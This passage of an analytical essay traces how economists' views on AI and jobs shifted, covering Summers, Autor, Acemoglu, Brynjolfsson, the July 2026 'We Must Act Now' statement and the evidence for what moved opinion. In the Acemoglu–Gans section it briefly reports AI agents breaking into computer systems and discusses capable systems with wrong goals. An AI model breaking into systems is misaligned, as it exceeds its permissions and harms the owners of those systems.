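| Machines cannot replace workers | 300 | 100 | $17,321 | $87 | 50% |
| Machines can replace workers | 200 | 200 | $20,000 | $50 | 25% |

Owners move machines into workers' jobs until a machine earns the same $50 in either use. Output rises by 15% and the wage falls by 42%. With 700 machines, output would double to $40,000, but the wage would still be $50, because a worker here can never earn more than the machine that could replace them. Summers suspected that something like this was already happening, and that some groups of workers might eventually be unable to earn enough to live on.

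Two years later, at a Washington panel in February 2015, Summers sounded quite different. He asked how technology could be transforming work when productivity figures for the past dozen years were "dismal". He argued that a shop replacing its cashiers with machines has to install the machines first, so we should see installers hired before cashiers are fired. He blamed too little demand for workers and called the hope that training would solve the problem "fundamentally an evasion". The Roosevelt Institute's *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015) presented his remarks as a decisive rebuttal.

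Summers had backed away from the idea that automation explained the weak job market of the time, a narrower change than that title implies. He told the same panel that it was "fine" to believe the effects would come later, so his forecast for the next generation could still stand.

### David Autor

Autor expressed the same optimism about jobs in both of his poll votes. He strongly agreed in 2014 that automation had not historically reduced US employment, and in 2017 he disagreed that robots and AI were likely to raise long-term unemployment substantially. On the 2015 panel with Summers, he gave similar reasons for "some skepticism about how fast things are actually moving". The pay advantage of graduates had stopped growing, productivity growth was slow, and many of the new jobs were in services that required little education.

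His views on pay and on the technology changed more. In May 2022 he published a review of the field, *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, whose subtitle goes from "unbridled enthusiasm" to "qualified optimism" to "vast uncertainty". He divided four decades of research into four stages: the education race in Katz and Murphy's formula, routine tasks and job polarisation, Acemoglu and Restrepo's contest between automation and new tasks, and uncertainty about AI. AI learns from examples and can do things nobody knows how to write down as rules, so economists can no longer say with much confidence which tasks machines will take over.

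Autor concluded that economists had lost some of their traditional optimism as their understanding improved. He declined to make a gloomy forecast from this trend, because he thought that would treat the future as "a fate to be divined" when people could still shape it.

The review is a limited guide to how the profession as a whole changed its views. Autor helped create the research on routine tasks and has worked closely with Acemoglu, and specialists in growth or business cycles may never have passed through the stages he describes. The optimism he reports losing was mainly about who gains from technology, so the review isn't evidence that labour economists had come to expect mass unemployment. It does show that at least one leading specialist was very uncertain about AI six months before ChatGPT's release.

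Since then Autor has written more about what people should do. His 2024 essay described how AI could help workers without elite training, and his February 2026 paper with Acemoglu and Johnson discussed how to get such AI. According to Conversable Economist (2026), the paper's proposals include equalising the US tax treatment of spending on machinery and spending on training, which now favours machinery. Autor and the other co-directors of his MIT research centre also signed the July 2026 statement.

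### Two economists who moved little

William Nordhaus has been consistently sceptical. His 2015 paper on the singularity listed signs that would indicate accelerating growth, most of which were missing from the data, so later evidence could change his forecast. In 2023 he was the only member of the US panel to disagree that AI would raise growth substantially.

Cochrane has been consistent on policy. In his 2014 reply to Summers, he looked to incentives to explain why men were not working. In July 2026, according to Axios, he was glad that nobody had tried to "steer" the steam engine and argued that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. He objects to intervention whether AI's effects turn out large or small, so more evidence about their size would give him little reason to change his position.

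### Erik Brynjolfsson, who was early

Brynjolfsson had argued since 2011 that technology was advancing faster than workers could adapt. He and Andrew McAfee defended that position against Autor and Summers at the 2015 panel, and the Roosevelt Institute published a scathing account of their performance. The evidence at the time favored the critics, since productivity growth was slow, and unemployment fell for years afterward.

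He is now more cautious in his claims about technology's current effect on jobs than he was in 2011, when he partly blamed it for high unemployment. In August 2026 he said there was still no sign of economy-wide job destruction, although the dashboard he runs with ADP shows employment of young workers in exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4% a year. He has also become more alarmed about the future because, as he said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release, AI capabilities are "advancing far faster than our understanding of the economic implications".

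Brynjolfsson already favored AI that works with people before the July statement. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, he argued that AI designed to imitate people takes away their bargaining power, while AI that extends their abilities does not.

### Daron Acemoglu

Acemoglu made one important change before most of the events in this history. He told Tyler Cowen in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026) that for the first 15 years of his career he had treated technology as a black box, as most economists did. Examining how technology works led to his work with Restrepo on tasks, and then to the finding that robots had lowered employment and wages in the American areas that received most of them.

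That work gave Acemoglu a reputation as a critic of automation, which he rejects. "I am not, 100 percent not, against automation," he told Cowen. He objects to automation without enough new tasks for people. Cowen cited a new study of France in which automation had not reduced the labour share. Acemoglu answered that the evidence from firms and industries very clearly shows a reduction, but admitted that the national picture is more complicated. Cowen then objected that wages are high in the US and that, if pay in company shares is included, the labour share has fallen only from 62% to 60%. Acemoglu deferred discussion of the labour share, but credited much of America's post-war wage growth to new tasks, which he said make up 40–50% of the work people do today.

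Acemoglu's public position on AI has changed little. In 2023 he told the Clark Center that he was "uncertain" whether AI would raise growth substantially, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, because he saw no evidence that firms could use language models effectively in production. In August 2024, a few months after circulating his small estimate of AI's productivity gains, he warned in Fortune that the hype would last a while and do more damage than experts expected (Acemoglu 2024). In late 2025 he doubted that the gains would be substantial. In April 2026 he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI of widespread automation within a few years, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*.

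His fullest recent account is *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, an essay in the first issue of The Humanist Review of AI, in July 2026. He restated his 2024 forecast that AI would replace no more than 5% of human work within ten years. He expected AI to become able to automate about 20% of work, mostly simple office tasks, and firms to automate about a quarter of that. He put the gain in GDP at about 1.5%, near the top of the range in his 2024 paper.

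He also admitted that the models had improved far faster than he and many others expected. He didn't raise the forecast, because he still saw few applications that were easy to adopt and changed how firms produce things. Electricity was his main precedent. New York and London had central power stations by 1881, yet only about half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s.

He drew the same lesson from his own experience. After a repetitive strain injury in 1997, he began using Dragon NaturallySpeaking, speech-recognition software that was already about 95% accurate. He expected it to improve rapidly, but the company's new owner collapsed within months of buying it, and later owners concentrated on hospitals and businesses. By his account, the version for ordinary computers is only a little better than it was in 2000. Getting even 1% of words wrong can reverse the meaning of a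 sentence, so the user still has to check everything.

The essay explains persuasively why good technology can take years to become useful, but Dragon is a poor guide to how long AI will take. One badly run owner could hold back speech recognition on home computers, while several well-funded companies now compete to sell AI. His own method also gives reason to doubt the 5% figure. If the models are much better than he expected in 2024, both the 20% and the savings on each task should probably be higher, and he would need evidence that adoption has been slower than he assumed to justify keeping the total the same.

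Acemoglu's worries have changed more. According to Lichtenberg, he now says recent advances have made him more concerned about near-term disruption. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy* quotes him telling the New York Times that if AI did to white-collar work what robots did to factories, only faster, it "would be really disruptive, really costly for people's livelihoods". That forecast is conditional, and his overall view in the essay was that job losses would come slowly.

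### What the July statement commits its signatories to

"We Must Act Now", the statement that Brynjolfsson and his co-organisers released in July 2026, has only four sentences. Three of them are hedged.

| What signatories agreed | Key word | What a signatory can still expect |
|---|---|---|
| AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years | "may" | Steady, unremarkable improvement |
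| This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster | "could" | Growth close to its usual rate |
| It could bring large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards | "could" | Little change in either |
| Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics and to steer AI so that it complements people | "must" | Large or small effects, provided he or she thinks steering is worthwhile |

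The only firm commitment is to a policy view. Someone who expects small effects can have at least two reasons to make it.

An economist can reasonably want governments to prepare for a transformation that she doesn't expect, because unlikely outcomes can matter a great deal. Suppose she sees a 95% chance that AI adds 1.5% to GDP over ten years and a 5% chance that it doubles GDP. The most likely outcome is a gain that hardly anyone would notice, but her average forecast is a gain of 6.4%, and more than three-quarters of that comes from the unlikely case. Korinek made a version of this argument when he said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

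Acemoglu gave a different reason. He said he had helped revise the text and "did not feel like I could sign the initial version" (quoted in Smith 2026, *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*). He cared most about the ending, on steering AI to complement people, which he said he had advocated for more than a decade. He had indeed told the Richmond Fed (2023) that AI should be regulated with workers' economic interests in mind.

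Acemoglu's low forecast for AI's productivity gains even strengthens his case for steering, because in the task model workers lose most from machines that add little to output. Three weeks before signing, he had told Fortune (2026) that "people are saying such stupid things" about AI automating every job, and signing did not require him to retract this.

Reports that took Acemoglu's signature as a sign that he had changed his forecast were mistaken. The Next Web put his and Simon Johnson's signatures under the heading "The sceptics blinked", though it added that Acemoglu still doubted AI would move as fast as its promoters claim. Brynjolfsson told the New York Times there had been "a notable change in the profession". The signed statement is weak evidence of such a change, because nobody asked the signatories whether they would have signed the same text five years earlier.

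The signatories included people with very different expectations. The AP's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thought it "highly plausible that AI will drastically transform our economies", a much stronger claim than "could". Some signatories also had a professional interest in AI. Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action on AI's economic impact* listed OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, and noted that Korinek had joined Anthropic's economic research team in March.

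### Those who refused

Economists who objected publicly mostly objected to the letter's fourth sentence. McAfee, Brynjolfsson's co-author for 15 years, contrasts most sharply with Acemoglu. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee (2026) found "may" and "could" too weak, since he thinks a transformation is somewhere between likely and certain, though he doubted it would be as fast as the letter implied. He also disliked that the letter mentioned job losses before gains in living standards, which he thought would feed public hostility to AI. The call to steer AI disappointed him most. His own version says that AI "is likely to" become radically more powerful, and replaces steering with the ability to respond quickly to problems.

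Acemoglu signed, while McAfee, who expected larger effects from AI, refused. The number of signatures therefore reflects support for intervention more than how large economists expect AI's effects to be.

Noah Smith gave three main reasons for refusing. He feared that people would associate him with whatever policies the organisers proposed later. He thought steering was impossible, because inventors do not know whether a technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt, for example, could not have foreseen most uses of steam power in 1765. Smith also doubted that any panel of experts would steer better than companies do, because he thought Acemoglu's own predictions had been poor.

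Smith's argument is strong against officials choosing which AI research to fund, but weaker against the tax change that Acemoglu and Autor propose, because taxing machinery and training equally doesn't require anyone to predict how a technology will develop. Acemoglu also thinks employers can choose how to use a technology after it is invented. He told Cowen that when Japanese, South Korean and some German carmakers introduced robots, they redesigned jobs to create new tasks, while American carmakers did not.

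J. Bradford DeLong of Berkeley, whose newsletter republished Smith's essay, was more ambivalent. He shared the suspicion of vague calls to act but wasn't sure he would have refused to sign if asked. He thought the changes might take 30 years, as has been usual since 1870, and found the call to "act now to understand" contradictory. The political scientist Dave Karpf called the statement "remarkably anodyne" and suggested its purpose was to put an urgent title above a list of Nobel laureates that included sceptics.

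### Acemoglu and Joshua Gans, October 2026

In early October Acemoglu posted a question about AI on Twitter each day, and Joshua Gans of Toronto answered each one. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects the questions and answers. The first question was whether the danger is superintelligence or what Acemoglu calls distorted intelligence. Earlier in the year, AI agents had broken into computer systems. Acemoglu suspected that the cause was training models to pursue goals that nobody can specify fully, and that such models become more likely to malfunction as people demand more from them. He wanted to confine AI to safe uses.

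Gans thought the two dangers could coexist, because a system can be extremely capable and still have the wrong goals, as AI safety researchers have long feared. He agreed with Acemoglu that the people who train AI build their own preferences into it. But he argued that confining AI would stop most experimentation and leave the rest to a few organisations. He preferred to deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with people who behave badly. He acknowledged a bias, since a cautious regulator would probably ban his own AI start-up's use of the technology.

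Acemoglu then asked how anyone could claim that AI will transform society and still want to leave decisions about it to experts. He set out the case for experts fairly, including the arguments that voters are polarised, that few of them understand AI and that competition will discipline the companies. He replied that polarisation can be overcome, and that large decisions sometimes bring societies together. He also agreed in passing that AI is "potentially very important and transformative". That doesn't contradict his July forecast, because the 5% figure covers only the work AI would replace, and his question was also about science, communication and politics.

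## What moved the profession: competing explanations compared

People's accounts of their own changes of mind are unreliable, and a few famous economists don't represent the whole profession. Another approach is to work out, for each likely cause, when it should have changed opinion and whose opinion it should have changed first, then compare those predictions with the record.

Economists' views changed less than the headlines suggest. The Chicago panels' votes on growth barely moved between 2023 and late 2025, but economists paid far more attention to AI, worried more about educated workers, and took some outcomes more seriously even though they still thought them unlikely.

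| Possible cause | When opinion should move | Who should move first | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment and wage data | After August 2025 | Labour economists | Poor for the rise in concern, better for the stable forecasts |
| Demonstrations and personal use of AI | Late 2022, late 2024, early 2026 | Heavy users | Good for individuals, untested for the profession |
| Workplace experiments | From 2023 | Economists who study firms and work | Good for productivity estimates, poor for fears |
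| Models with bad outcomes | From 2018 | Theorists | Too early to be the trigger |
| New people | Gradually | Newcomers, while others stay put | Partial |
| Peers, funders and AI companies | After prominent people speak or money arrives | People with ties | Ties mostly came after the change |

### Employment and wage data

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first reported the decline among young workers in August 2025, but economists' interest in AI had already risen. libertylensecon (2025), in *A Word Count Analysis of AEA and AFA Programs*, counted the words in session names and paper titles at the American Economic Association's annual meetings from 2011. "AI" ranked 29th in January 2025, after missing the top 50 a year earlier. It was by far the hottest topic at that meeting, according to Planet Money's *What America's top economists are saying about AI and inequality* (2025). Organisers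 assemble the programme months ahead, so much of this work must have begun by early or mid-2024.

Some economists also expect large effects despite the data. In the April 2026 article that the Oman Observer republished, Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania said he didn't think AI had hit the labour market yet, "but I think it's coming".

The data better explain why forecasts did not change. An economist who forecasts from past trends and sees low unemployment and no clear effect of chatbots in Denmark has little reason to change a growth forecast. The best evidence that data changed opinion is the Indeed survey, in which most respondents had become more worried about graduates' jobs over the previous year. The findings on young workers spread at roughly that time, but so did AI agents, so the survey can't separate their effects.

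### What AI can do, and economists' own use of it

Economists who describe a change of mind usually mention something they saw AI do. Alex Imas began to think AI might matter at least as much as the Industrial Revolution after seeing OpenAI's first reasoning model. Molly Kinder, a policy researcher then at the Brookings Institution, changed her view after she used coding agents and found she no longer needed students to do basic research.

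Furman built a system called Paperwright, which spends two to ten hours turning a short prompt into an economics paper. According to EconoTimes, one attempt produced 65 pages in about six hours, and he judged it below the standard of a mid-level journal. He thinks part of the public disagreement comes from different ideas of what current AI can do. Some people still talk about AI making up facts, a problem he considers barely relevant to today's agents.

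If personal use changes opinions, economists should have moved more than other social scientists, because they use the tools more. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, reported in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Economists had the highest adoption rate for coding agents of any field, at 39%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more*. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so an outside check is useful. In *AI Survey Questions and Results*, from APPAM, an association of public policy researchers, 84% of respondents had used general assistants in the past year and 29% had used coding tools or agents.

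These surveys show who uses the tools, but not how using them affects economists' forecasts. A proper test would compare the same economists' forecasts from before and after they started using the tools. Even then, economists might become more impressed by AI but barely change their growth forecasts.

Economists' personal use of AI is also a biased guide to its effects on the wider economy, because they spend much of their day analysing data and writing on a computer, which AI does unusually well. Furman makes a similar point about the White House, where he thinks many junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, are safer from automation than senior staff at the Council of Economic Advisers, who mostly write analysis.

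Others with similar experience drew different conclusions. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin 2026) collects some of them. Casey Mulligan, a former chief economist at the council, built AI tools in two federal offices and said they had increased demand for economists. Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, asked where senior people would come from if junior jobs disappeared. Seeing what AI can do is therefore the best explanation of why some economists became more impressed by it, but they can still disagree about its effect on jobs.

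### Experiments and models

The early workplace experiments changed the numbers economists used to estimate productivity gains from AI. Acemoglu used the results to reach a small estimate, and Aghion and Bunel used similar evidence to reach a much larger one. But the experiments do little to explain the growing concern about jobs, since most found that AI helped workers, especially weaker ones.

Theoretical models came too early to have triggered the change in economists' views. By 2018 economists had a respectable model in which automation lowers wages and another in which growth accelerates without limit, but few of their colleagues took up the subject. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Are Economists Open to AI?*, sorted 53,585 papers from elite journals by subject and classed 495 of them, less than 1%, as being about AI, compared with 3,926 on attitudes to risk. The journals also cover management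 and marketing, so the count is an imperfect measure of economists' interest.

Wang and Ge's main evidence is consistent with an early change in economists' views. They used a language model to score 1.26 million posts from 2012 to 2024 on Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum for economists. Posts about AI became less open and more hostile for several years. Openness began to recover in 2018, the year Acemoglu and Restrepo published their model and well before ChatGPT was released.

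But the scores measure the tone of replies, and an economist can be enthusiastic about machine learning as a statistical method without expecting it to change the economy. Topic and year account for well under 1% of the variation in tone, and Wang and Ge warn that the forum doesn't represent the profession. The economic models probably mattered most after 2022, when economists who had become worried could express their concerns in equations their colleagues already accepted.

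### New people

If newcomers caused the change, it should have been slow, and established economists should have kept their old opinions. But some of the best-documented changes of opinion were among established economists, including Furman, Imas and Olivier Blanchard. Membership of the Chicago panel also changed too slowly to explain a shift in attention that took about two years.

Age may matter to forecasts, however. When Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced economists, the growth forecast under rapid AI progress fell. The same adjustment also gave more weight to people outside Europe, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to age.

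Economists new to the subject matter more than economists new to the profession. They didn't come mainly from less prestigious institutions. Chan (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Field of Economics*, found that economists at better-regarded institutions were more likely to write about AI or use its methods. AI also helps people write more papers on every topic, but that doesn't fully explain the subject's growth. The economics blogger paulgp found that annual growth in working papers on one large preprint site had risen only from 14% to 19%.

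By May 2026 the American Economic Association's *AEA Papers and Proceedings* (2026) listed a distinguished lecture on AI and productivity, but interest was still uneven. In June, The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (2026) called most academic economists "oddly uninterested" in AI's effects and reported that the centre of the field was moving out of universities.

### Colleagues, funders and AI companies

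In 2026 Google hired Imas, and Anthropic hired Korinek and Charles Jones, according to *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku 2026). All three are on leave from their universities. The companies seem to have hired people who already thought the subject important, rather than changed their opinions with money. Imas dates his change of mind to 2024, and the other two had been publishing on advanced AI for years before they were hired.

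Ties to AI companies could still affect what economists study and publish from now on. Brad Carson, who chairs a political action committee backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him papers that their new employers wouldn't let them publish. He didn't name the firms. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought even the prospect of a job at an AI company could narrow what researchers choose to study or recommend.

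Companies also control the data. Keynes (2026) cites a worrying precedent in the Financial Times column *هل يسقط الاقتصاديون في فخ «المال والبيانات»؟* ("Will economists fall into the trap of 'money and data'?"). European papers that relied on data from online platforms looked disproportionately at effects on consumers, at the expense of subjects such as workers' rights.

However, Keynes also reports that Anthropic's economists published in advance their method for measuring job disruption, so that they couldn't hide a bad result. One researcher told her that the available grants were too small to tempt leading academics to change or suppress findings.

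Funders can influence what economists study without changing their findings. Tax Research UK's *Who will fund the economic heretics* (2026) summarises an argument by Stephen Kinsella of the University of Limerick that money, prestige and jobs will draw economists towards AI and away from other topics. He compares AI funding with that of the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which supported critics of mainstream economics after 2008 without transforming the field. He expects AI companies to have more influence because they are building institutions as well as paying individuals.

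Readers seem to allow for some of this. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) surveyed economists and other Americans for *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. Respondents valued a paper less when its authors had a conflict of interest, particularly with a private organisation, or when it relied on restricted data. It isn't obvious which opinion an AI company would want to pay for, though. Anthropic's chief executive predicts heavy job losses, while Google published a report in July 2026 finding that AI was helping workers, not replacing them.

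If peer pressure drove the change, we would expect it to be sudden and to come with little new evidence. In the blog post *Economists, mobilize*, joelbkr, a former economist who works with Tom Cunningham, calls on economists to start a "preference cascade", in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves express it once enough others do. He says he knows tenured professors at top-ten departments who agree with him in private. The rapid growth in signatures on the July 2026 statement looks like a cascade, but the statement was worded so mildly that signing it revealed little about opinions the signers had kept to themselves.

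### Two earlier changes of mind

Economists have revised strongly held opinions before, and surveys of the profession recorded some of those changes. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase. In 1994 they reported that employment at the New Jersey restaurants had not fallen relative to those in Pennsylvania, although the standard model of a competitive labour market predicted it would.

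Card and Krueger's minimum-wage study did not immediately persuade the profession. David Neumark and William Wascher re-examined the question with payroll records and found job losses, and Card and Krueger replied with official data that again showed little effect. The Nobel laureate James Buchanan compared economists who denied the standard prediction, that higher minimum wages reduce employment, to physicists who claimed that water runs uphill. Card later said he had lost many friends over the work.

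Periodic surveys by other economists asked whether a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. The share who agreed, including those with reservations, was 90% in the late 1970s, 79% in 1990 and about 74% in 2000. About two-thirds of that fall came before Card and Krueger published. In 2013 the Chicago panel answered a different question, splitting almost evenly on whether a $9 federal minimum would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find work.

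Comparing neighbouring places probably changed economists' views on the minimum wage more than any single result did. Other researchers could use this method whenever a state raised its minimum wage, and by 2019 one team had studied 138 such increases. Theory also helped, once labour economists paid more attention to models in which employers have the power to hold wages down. Prestige helped both sides, since Card and Krueger were at Princeton and Buchanan had a Nobel prize.

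Economists' views on trade changed faster than their views on automation, but by less. In 2012 nobody on the Chicago panel disagreed that trade with China made most Americans better off. A year later Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson published *The China Syndrome*, which compared 722 local labour markets and attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. The affected places had higher unemployment and lower wages for years afterwards.

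Economists changed their minds about how quickly people recover from import competition, though few turned against trade. In 2019 Krugman wrote that he and others had missed how badly imports could hurt particular communities. The evidence of this harm met less resistance than Card and Krueger's minimum-wage result, probably because trade theory had always predicted that some people would lose. It mainly contradicted an assumption that workers would move or find other jobs fairly soon.

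These cases suggest that good data persuade economists quickly when the finding fits a model they already use, and slowly when it doesn't. Job losses from AI would now fit, because the task model allows for them. The dispute over young workers still resembles the minimum wage debate in that both sides accept much of the raw data but disagree about which workers or firms to compare. In the AI dispute, the technology also changes before anyone can finish replicating a study.

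### How experts in other fields revise their beliefs

Research on scientists offers some support for the idea that fields change as their members change. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

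Azoulay and his co-authors found little sign that most star scientists had been blocking rivals through journals or grants. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a field that a star and close colleagues dominated. The study measured publications, not beliefs, so it can't show whether anyone already in the field changed their mind. Economists working on AI may face a weaker version of the same deterrent, because a small group wrote most of the standard models.

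The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument alone changes minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which later ran the economists' survey, recruited 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and most of the rest experts on particular risks. Over several months, they forecast the chance of human extinction from AI and other causes, first alone and then in teams, where they exchanged arguments and earned rewards for persuading others.

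The superforecasters and AI experts hardly converged. At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at about 3%. The superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it about 9%. AI did so in July 2025. Accuracy on such short-term questions was unrelated to a forecaster's estimate of the long-term danger.

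This is evidence against the idea that economists will settle their disagreement about AI through debate. It is also a reason to expect that surprises in AI progress will change forecasts of AI's capabilities much more than forecasts of their effects.

### Slow to see a break, slow to raise a false alarm

Economists who forecast from past data have avoided many mistakes. An economist who ignored Leontief's comparison of workers with horses and the alarm over Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate, and expected unemployment to stay in its usual range, would have been right. False alarms can also do harm. Governments may restrict a useful technology or spend money on the wrong problem, and the public may stop listening before a real emergency.

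The same habit is least useful when something has no precedent. Joelbkr recalls coming home to Britain in March 2020 in protective gear while his family laughed at him, and says that talking to economists about AI feels similar. The China shock is a better-documented warning. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the paper that persuaded economists appeared in 2013, after most of the damage had been done. If AI displaced office workers within five years, evidence of that quality would arrive too late to help them.

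A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that an economist gives a 5% chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years. She then learns that total employment is stable, and that AI can already complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day, which she had expected to happen years later.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if a transformation is coming | Chance of seeing it if not | Her revised probability |
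|---|---|---|---|
| Calm employment data | 80% | 95% | 4.2% |
| AI finishes day-long tasks early | 90% | 30% | 13.6% |
| Both | 72% | 28.5% | 11.7% |

Calm data lower her estimate only a little, because the early years of a transformation could look calm too. The demonstration nearly triples it, but that increase depends on her assumption that such a demonstration had a 30% chance of occurring even without a transformation. Sceptics would dispute that figure, and they can point to radiology, where AI learned to read scans but hospitals still ran short of radiologists. If she put the chance at 80%, the demonstration alone would raise her estimate only to 5.6%.

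Past data can't settle that figure because there are few comparable cases. Better current data might help. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI for a time, told Tiku that watching a company redesign its whole workflow can show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker, but records of chatbot use can't.
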